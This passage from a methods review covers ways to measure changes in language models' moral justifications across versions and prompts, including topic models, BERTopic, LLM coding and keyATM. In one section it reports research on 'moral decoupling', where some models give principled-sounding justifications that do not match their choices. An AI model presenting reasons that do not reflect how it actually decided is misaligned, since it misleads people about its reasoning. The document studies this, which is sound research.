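In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave 13 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas on subjects such as stealing food, breaking a promise and telling a patient the truth. In separate prompts, they asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step before answering, or to answer as a moral philosopher.

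They coded the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasons at stages 1 and 2 concern punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 concern social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 concern abstract principles such as social contracts and universal rights. Language models again did the coding and placed 86 per cent of responses at stages 5 and 6, whereas about half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. It was 5.20 for the direct prompt, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt, but the differences between prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

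Both studies can be right, partly because they varied different things. Kasat and colleagues never required a model to state its choice first. Even their direct prompt let it give its reasons before its answer.

Their coding was also too coarse to detect the change that Samway and colleagues found. Suppose one justification in the accountant's dilemma is "Shareholders have a right to honest accounts" and another is "Honest accounts protect thousands of people's savings." The first appeals to a right and the second to consequences, but a coder could reasonably place both at stage 5. A model could therefore switch entirely from one kind of reason to the other without changing its stage.

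The lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that prompts have no effect. If every response had been at stage 5 or 6, an average of 5.20 would mean that 20 per cent were at stage 6, and an average of 5.61 that 61 per cent were. That would be a large shift towards universal principles, and an STM might well detect it as a change in topic prevalence. With only 13 models and six dilemmas, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

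Some of the study's figures also conflict. In the overall results, 10 per cent of responses are at stage 4, but in the breakdown by model, only two of the 13 models gave stage 4 responses, at about 11 per cent each, which would be under 2 per cent overall. Three different judge models gave similar average stages, but the researchers did not compare the judges' codes with human ones. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, the judges may also have learned to associate the language of rights and principles with good moral reasoning.

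The findings of *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) are compatible with this study, although they too seem to contradict it. The paper reports that prompts based on values and ethical theories improved the accuracy of moral classifications and the quality of the reasoning in tests of 12 open models, but a justification can become more coherent without moving to a different stage.

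### What a longer list of reasons reveals

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used a much more detailed taxonomy to compare language models' justifications with people's. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and 51,776 judgments by other users. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the dilemmas without the forum's distinctive language. They then asked language models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given, each with a short rationale.

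The researchers used an existing classifier to extract 3,783 different value expressions from the rationales, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". They grouped similar expressions by computer, and five annotators refined the groups into 60 values. This taxonomy is closer to an STM than the others are because its categories come from the texts rather than being chosen in advance, but people still decided the boundaries between values.

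The models relied on far fewer values than people did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 per cent. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The computer's original groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a measure where 1 means clearly separate, so distinctions between similar values may be unreliable. But the gap between models and people remains when similar values are merged. Care, compassion and well-being together make up 30.2 per cent of the models' mentions and 10.6 per cent of people's. An STM with 20 topics could test whether a newer version's justifications are spread more evenly over the common topics.

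Russo and colleagues also found a large prompt effect. For each dilemma, they drew a few values that people often mention in similar cases and told the model to use them in its judgment. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent. A prompt can therefore broaden the reasons in the text, but this prompt named the values, so the models may have just repeated them. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts designed to avoid this problem. They ask models to "evaluate from multiple perspectives" and never mention duties, consequences or virtues, though the researchers consider whether the word "perspectives" might encourage cost-benefit reasoning.

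A prompt can also change the reasons a model gives without mentioning any reasons itself. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justification to the apparent identity of the person asking. A system prompt that describes the user as religious or conservative could have this effect, so an STM study should treat it as a separate condition.

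The rule for counting reasons can matter as much as the taxonomy. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), duty appears in about 50 per cent of DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning texts on a set of everyday dilemmas, but it is the main reason in only about 14 per cent. Suppose a justification mainly discusses harm and briefly mentions a duty:

| Counting rule | Harm | Duty |
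|---|---|---|
| Every reason counts equally | 50% | 50% |
| The second reason counts half as much as the first | 67% | 33% |
| Only the main reason counts | 100% | 0% |
| Share of words, as in an STM (40 words on harm, 10 on duty) | 80% | 20% |

Samway and colleagues used the rule in the second row, which gives the third reason one-third the weight of the first. A researcher who compares her topic shares with published figures needs to know which rule produced those figures, because a difference in counting rules alone could make the results disagree.

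### Differences between versions and developers

None of these studies compares a current model with its predecessor on moral justifications coded by theme. The closest evidence comes from Samway and colleagues, who tested four open models at intermediate stages of training, first after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and again after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of answers where one is marked as better).

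The consequentialist share fell by 2 to 8 points in the three larger models and rose by 3 or 4 points in the smallest. The average fall across all four models is about 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so four models are too few to establish whether the share generally falls or rises. An STM study could repeat this comparison with more models and dilemmas, because the developers have published the model from each stage.

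Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with similar ordinary models. The reasoning models' consequentialist share was about 8 points higher on average (p = 0.04). But the researchers coded the reasoning models' own deliberation and the ordinary models' prompted reasoning, so the kind of text, as well as the training, could explain the difference.

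Across all dilemmas, they found no significant relationship between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its balance of deontological and consequentialist reasons. But more capable models gave more deontological reasons in dilemmas where the two groups were the same size, and more consequentialist reasons where the sizes differed. These trends largely cancelled out when the dilemmas were combined. Opposite changes could similarly cancel out in an STM study, leaving a version effect near zero.

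*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six developers. The models rated 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, on a scale from 0 to 4 for how wrong the action was, and could add a comment explaining each rating. Most of the descriptions illustrate a violation of one moral foundation: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions.

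On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average and put less weight on loyalty and authority.

Kirgis calls these results "provocative, but preliminary" and says the small sample of responses and questions is the greatest threat to their validity. He also has only one human survey for comparison and can't tell which part of training produced the differences. The trend with capability is based on a few models per developer (only two each for DeepSeek and xAI) and on a plot that compresses the ratings into two dimensions.

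That trend is in the ratings, but he also analysed the comments, scoring how close their words are in meaning to words for each foundation's virtue and vice, such as *care* and *harm*. xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the ratings showed a similar difference. An STM could test whether this difference also appears in dilemmas, where foundations conflict. The ratings also suggest that newer versions will write less about loyalty, but they could write more if they explain why loyalty should not decide the case.

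Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found that models' explanations differed less in themes than in wording. They asked seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, for verdicts and explanations on 10,826 Reddit dilemmas. They then trained classifiers to detect six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations in relationships, and social norms. Harm was the most common theme. PaLM 2, an older Google model, mentioned harm less than the others did and wrote more about obligations in relationships.

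Overall, each theme appeared in the explanations about as often as in the dilemmas. The models may have chosen reasons that suited each dilemma, or they may have just restated it. The researchers trained their classifiers on dilemmas, so an explanation that repeats how someone got hurt could count as an appeal to harm even if the model based its verdict on something else. An STM study that removed text copied from the dilemma might find larger differences between models.

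Their word comparison includes a baseline that the exam study by McGee and colleagues lacked, which is the similarity between repeated explanations by the same model. Explanations of the same dilemma by different models had an average cosine similarity between 0.25 and 0.40, while repeated explanations by one model reached as high as 0.68 (for Claude Haiku). At least for Claude Haiku, wording differs much more from other models' explanations than between its own. Kasat and colleagues also found that vocabulary differed between model families even though nearly all the models reasoned at the same stages. A researcher should therefore expect the content covariate to show differences in wording even if topic prevalence hardly changes.

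### Do the reasons match the choices?

A newer version may write more about harm without giving harm more weight in its decisions. Kasat and colleagues tested whether reasons and choices are associated by comparing the stage of each justification with the chosen action. The association was fairly strong overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

However, some models often gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen reasoning model. The researchers suggest that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning separately from how they decide, but acknowledge that outputs alone can't prove this.

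The evidence for decoupling depends on treating some actions as less mature than others. But Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. In the doctor-patient dilemma, for example, nearly all the models chose the action that the researchers classified as following a rule. If that action was telling the truth, a model could consistently justify it with a stage 5 or 6 reason, such as the patient's right to decide about treatment.

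The study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen does not rely on this assumption, and it shows that two versions can use similar themes but make quite different choices. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the six themes at similar rates, but GPT-3.5 blamed only the person who posted the dilemma in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.

Themes and verdicts were still related within each model. For instance, GPT-4 cleared the poster 15 per cent more often when its explanation mentioned fairness. But the dilemma can influence both the explanation and the verdict. If a post describes someone refusing an unfair demand, the explanation will probably mention fairness and the verdict will probably favour that person, whether or not fairness led to the verdict.

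Samway and colleagues found that models' reasons correlated more strongly with how often they saved the larger group when the reasoning came before the choice than when it came after. They suggest that reasoning written beforehand is a better guide to the decision, but note that they can't establish causation. The correlation is also between models' averages, so it doesn't show that the reasons in a particular response determined its choice. Because timing may affect how much the reasons reveal, a researcher should not pool reasoning written before a choice with explanations written after it.

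She can test whether a shift in topics reflects a change in decisions by varying the facts that the reasons refer to. For example, the missing money could threaten many colleagues' jobs in half of the prompts about the accountant and make no practical difference to anyone in the other half. Suppose the newer version writes more about harm than the older one. If the threat to jobs raises the newer version's rate of reporting from 40 to 80 per cent, but the older version's only from 55 to 65 per cent, the newer version's choices are also more sensitive to harm. If the threat raises both rates by 10 points, the model's justifications have changed, but there is no sign that harm has more influence on its choices.

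## When does another method of text comparison serve better?

Several methods can be tested on one question from the invented study: did appeals to duty increase more between the older and newer versions under verdict prompts than under advice prompts? The STM estimated an increase of 8 percentage points under verdict prompts and 2 under advice prompts, a difference of 6 points with an interval from −1 to 13. Any other method would have to identify appeals to duty, measure them the same way in all four combinations of version and prompt, and estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

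### Grouping justifications by meaning

BERTopic, which appeared earlier as a rival to LDA, groups whole texts by meaning. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each justification into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together, even if they share few words.
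2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses these lists, which typically contain hundreds of numbers, into much shorter ones. With so many dimensions, a text's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest one, so groups are hard to find.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for regions where many texts lie close together and treats each region as a topic. It labels texts outside these regions as outliers.
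4. The software finds the words that are most characteristic of each cluster.

The last step gives each word this weight:

weight = count in the cluster × log(1 + *A* / count in all clusters)

*A* is the average number of words per cluster. If *A* is 3,000 and *promise* occurs 60 times in the duties cluster and 100 times overall, its weight is 60 × log(31) = 206. The word *should* might occur 100 times in the cluster but 2,000 times overall, which gives it a weight of only 92. The researcher can also compute the weights from one version's texts alone, without repeating the clustering, to see how a topic's wording differs between versions.

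Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, tested both methods on 14,238 survey answers in which American childcare providers described their biggest challenges. The answers averaged 15.6 words, and about a third had five words or fewer. The researchers prepared the text in three ways for the STM and five for BERTopic. They then fitted each of the eight set-ups with six different topic counts and three random starts, for a total of 144 runs.

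| | STM | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|
| Average coherence (NPMI) | −0.08 to −0.07 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Text kept | 52–58% of words | 59–73% of answers |
| Topics that kept at least four of their top five words after typing errors were corrected | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

BERTopic also produced topics that were easier to interpret. It separated housing, debt and health insurance, while one STM topic combined *financial*, *covid* and *government*. BERTopic did best when the researchers added the survey question to each answer before computing the embedding, which gave one-word answers some context.

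These results favour BERTopic for finding themes in very short texts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The study did not try spectral initialisation, the *stm* package's default, which might have made the STM's topics more stable. NPMI was also a poor guide to human judgments in the study by Hoyle and colleagues, where LDA did at least as well as BERTopic. Justifications of about 100 words also give an STM much more text to learn from than 15-word answers do.

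### One cluster for two reasons

BERTopic assigns each document to a single topic, which is a serious drawback for moral justifications because they often weigh one reason against another. In the next example, every justification discusses only duty and harm, and BERTopic puts it in the cluster for whichever takes up more of the text:

| Prompt family | Duty's share of each text, older → newer | Change in topic prevalence (STM) | Change in the duties cluster (BERTopic) |
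|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 20% → 40% | +20 points | 0 |
| Advice | 45% → 55% | +10 points | +100 points |

The STM would correctly show the larger rise under verdict prompts, and BERTopic would show the opposite. Real clusters would be less tidy. BERTopic might create a third cluster for texts that discuss both reasons, but its size wouldn't show which reason had grown.

Grootendorst acknowledges the problem and suggests using the clustering algorithm's membership probabilities as approximate topic shares. However, a 60 per cent probability that a text belongs to the duties cluster doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the text is about duty. Clustering sentences instead of whole justifications would help with many texts, but not with a single sentence that combines topics, such as "a promise is a duty even when keeping it hurts a friend".

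BERTopic uses version and prompt only after forming the clusters, much as in LDA followed by regression. Jiang and colleagues therefore call its comparisons between groups mainly descriptive. A researcher could still calculate the difference between prompt families for each dilemma and get a standard error from the 40 values, but that standard error would not include uncertainty in the cluster assignments.

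Dropping outliers can create a false difference between versions. Suppose each version has 600 justifications, 150 of them in the duties cluster, and the older version has 150 outliers while the newer one has 250. If the researcher drops the outliers, the cluster's share appears to rise from 33 to 43 per cent, although it is 25 per cent of each version's justifications. She should keep the outliers in the denominator and report how many each version has.

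Like an STM's topics, the clusters may group justifications by dilemma. Everyone in the childcare survey answered the same question, but a justification about the accountant will probably be closest to others about the accountant. If each dilemma formed its own cluster, BERTopic would show no difference between versions.

### Can embeddings tell which reason wins?

Word counts can't distinguish "the promise outweighs the harm" from "the harm outweighs the promise". An embedding model takes word order into account, so in principle it can.

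In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested how well 29 embedding models detect changes in meaning. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and used a program to alter one of them, for example by swapping who did what to whom or by adding a negation. The models rated the altered sentence at least as similar to the original as the true paraphrase was in 21 per cent of cases with swapped roles and 29 per cent with negation. A close relative of BERTopic's default embedding model ranked 17th overall. Newer models may do better, but embeddings from the tested models don't reliably record which consideration outweighs which.

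Even a model that passes this test may not solve the problem for BERTopic. The two sentences about the promise differ in meaning, but they are still much closer to each other than to a sentence about organ donation, so BERTopic will probably put them in the same cluster.

A structural topic model ignores word order, but it can still estimate how much a version writes about duty. A researcher who wants to know how often duty is the deciding reason needs coders to read the justifications.

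### Asking a language model what changed

A newer approach produces written descriptions of how two groups of texts differ. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) builds on an existing method that starts from embeddings. In that method, a neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct each embedding from a small number of active features, each of which tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. A lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, then selects the features that best predict which group a text came from. Finally, a language model compares texts where a selected feature is strong with texts where it is absent, and describes the difference in a sentence.

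The regression predicts the version from the text, which is the reverse of what an STM does. Without covariates, the regression may select a feature that only reflects a difference in subject matter. Xu and colleagues offer two ways to account for covariates.

The first is to subtract the average for each subgroup, such as each dilemma. Suppose the strength of a feature for promises averages 0.8 in the broken-promise dilemma and 0.1 in a hospital dilemma. A strength of 0.9 in a broken-promise justification becomes +0.1, and a strength of 0.3 in a hospital justification becomes +0.2. The hospital text now stands out more because promises are unusual in that dilemma. The method also subtracts subgroup averages from the version labels and gives small subgroups extra weight. It assumes that a difference between versions has the same direction in every subgroup.

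The second way adds the product of each feature and each covariate to the regression. The regression can then select a feature because it distinguishes the versions under verdict prompts, even if it doesn't do so overall.

To test both, the researchers built collections of congressional bill summaries with known differences. In one test, the differences of interest lay in topics that were rare in one of the groups. In the other, they reversed direction between two periods. GPT-4.1 scored each generated description as the same as a true difference (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0), with these averages over ten runs:

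| Method | Rare topics (hardest setting) | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso without covariates | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subgroup averages subtracted, small subgroups reweighted | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Products of features and covariates | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Language model shown sample texts with covariate labels | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Language model shown examples of the true differences | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each of the two methods worked on the problem it was designed for but did no better than the ordinary lasso on the other problem. Simply showing a language model some texts and their covariates worked very badly.

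The researchers also tried the first method on congressional speeches and transcripts of maths lessons. Two experts per collection rated how helpful the hypotheses were. Those that only this method had found scored 3.1 out of 5, against 2.5 for those that only the ordinary lasso had found. The 3.1 is based on just five hypotheses.

For the question about duties, the researcher would need the second method, which has been tested only on artificial and extreme differences, where all the bills on a given subject belonged to one group in one period and to the other group in the next. The method might not detect a change of a few percentage points. Its output might also leave out duty if the versions differ more obviously in something else, such as how they open an answer. That output is a list of hypotheses, which she would still have to test on new justifications, so the method is most useful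 at the start of a study, when she wants to know what has changed and isn't looking for a particular reason such as duty.

### Coding the reasons directly

If the researcher already knows she is interested in duty, she can define it and have people or a language model check each justification against the definition. They code a justification as 1 if it appeals to duty and 0 if it doesn't. She can then compare the four combinations of version and prompt within each dilemma. A second code can record whether duty is the deciding reason. Samway and colleagues used this kind of language-model coding to compare reasons given before and after a choice.

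The result means what the definition says, which is a major advantage over a topic that someone has to interpret afterwards. Its accuracy depends on the coder, though. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which can arise when a language model performs worse on certain styles of writing. Two versions may well differ in style. Here the newer version often uses *owe* and *respect* without giving duty as a reason:

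| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications that really appeal to duty | 40% | 40% |
| Of these, coded as duty | 90% | 90% |
| Of the others, wrongly coded as duty | 5% | 15% |
| All justifications coded as duty | 39% | 45% |

The coder classifies 90 per cent of the justifications correctly, yet the newer version seems to appeal to duty 6 points more often. If the same error occurs under verdict and advice prompts, it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one change from the other. The error would give her a false answer if the newer version used *owe* and *respect* in passing only under verdict prompts.

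Real data contain errors of this kind. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compared regressions based on ChatGPT's codes with regressions based on experts' codes of the same interviews. For one code about low educational ambitions, the coefficient on refugee status was positive and significant with the experts' codes but negative and insignificant with ChatGPT's.

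Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, usually by missing a real effect. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to, with some set-ups, over 65 per cent for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. It approached 70 per cent for results near the significance threshold, and prompt wording explained very little of the risk. All 18 models predate the current generation, and none of the figures come from coding moral justifications by different model versions.

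The remedy is to have experts code a random sample as well. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed in a simulation that even with codes that were 90 per cent accurate, a 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. Their correction first uses the experts' codes to train a model that predicts the expert code for every document. For documents in the experts' sample, it then adjusts the prediction:

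corrected value = prediction + (expert code − prediction) / probability of being sampled

The researcher could have experts code one justification in five from every combination of dilemma, version and prompt family, or 240 in all. For example, the prediction for a group of texts might be 0.8 when only 60 per cent of them appeal to duty. Texts outside the sample keep the value 0.8, while sampled texts get 1.8 if the expert finds an appeal to duty and −3.2 if not. Although some of these values fall outside the range 0 to 1, their average over the whole group is 0.6, the true rate. She then uses the corrected values as the outcome in her regression. The initial predictions can come from any imperfect measure, including the STM's duties share.

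*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to code only 5 to 10 per cent of a collection, or 60 to 120 justifications here. That is probably too few for a question about an interaction. If 40 per cent of justifications appeal to duty and the texts are treated as independent, the difference between the two changes would have a standard error of about 15 points using the 240 expert codes alone. Coding all 1,200 justifications would reduce it to about 7. The standard error of the corrected estimate would fall between these figures, depending on how good the predictions are. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data, where such corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

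### Keywords as a middle course

A researcher who can name some words typical of a reason, but can't code many documents, can put those words into the topic model. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (Eshima, Imai and Sasaki, 2020) introduced keyATM for this purpose. Before fitting the model, she might define a duties topic with *duty*, *promise* and *obligation*, and a consequences topic with *harm*, *benefit* and *outcome*. She can also add topics without keywords, which could absorb vocabulary about hospitals and offices.

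Each keyword topic has two word distributions, one over its keywords and one over the whole vocabulary. The model estimates how often to draw from the first, so the keywords can end up with less weight than the researcher expected. If the topic draws from the keyword distribution 30 per cent of the time, and *promise* has a probability of 0.40 in that distribution and 0.01 in the other, the overall probability of *promise* in the topic is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127.

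The model can include version, prompt family and their interaction as prevalence covariates, using the same kind of regression as Mimno and McCallum's model. It has no content covariate, but a researcher can compare the versions' words within a topic after fitting it.

Eshima and colleagues compared keyATM with the STM on 7,497 Japanese election manifestos to test whether the governing party's candidates wrote more about national policy, as opposed to local spending, after a 1994 electoral reform. They took keywords for 16 topics from a separate survey of candidates and added 0, 5, 10 or 15 topics without keywords. With five extra topics, keyATM's estimate for national policy rose from about 71 per cent in 1993 to 90 per cent in 1996. The estimate rose similarly with 10 or 15 extra topics, but not without any. The STM's estimates varied much more with the number of topics.

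That stability would be valuable in a study of duties, where changing K from 20 to 30 could split the topic in two. However, the comparison somewhat favored keyATM, because the researchers matched the STM's topics to keyATM's and then judged both by keyATM's categories.

Poor keywords can also make the method fail. In a collection of congressional bills, the keywords for government operations rarely appeared in the relevant bills, and keyATM could not identify the topic. A keyword list might also suit one model version better than the other. If the older version writes *duty* and *obligation* where the newer one writes *owe* and *respect*, a list based on *duty* and *obligation* will pick up the older version's appeals more reliably. The researcher should take the keywords from a source outside the study, such as an existing moral dictionary, and check that both versions use them in some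 justifications left out of the analysis.

### Choosing a method

For the question about duties under two prompt families, coding with an expert-checked sample is the strongest choice because the researcher knows in advance which reason she is looking for. An STM serves better when she doesn't, because it can find reasons that nobody thought to put in a codebook and measure how much of each text they take up. It also requires no coders or per-document payment. She can inspect the words behind every topic, whereas the numbers in an embedding have no readable meaning. An STM and coding also work well in sequence. The researcher can use an STM to find reasons worth defining, then code justifications of new dilemmas to test whether those reasons changed.

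| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did appeals to a known reason rise more under one prompt family? | Coding and regression, with an expert-coded sample | Errors that differ between combinations of version and prompt |
| Which reason decides the case? | Coding | Coders who disagree about the main reason |
| Did a reason with familiar vocabulary become more prevalent? | keyATM | Keywords that suit one version better |
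| Which reasons take up more or less of the text, with no list in advance? | STM | Topics that follow the dilemmas |
| Does each version word the same reason differently? | STM with a content covariate | A new reason mistaken for new wording |
| What themes appear in very short answers or single sentences? | BERTopic | Mixed reasons in one cluster, and outliers |
| What differs between the versions at all? | Conditional hypothesis generation | Hypotheses that fail on new text |
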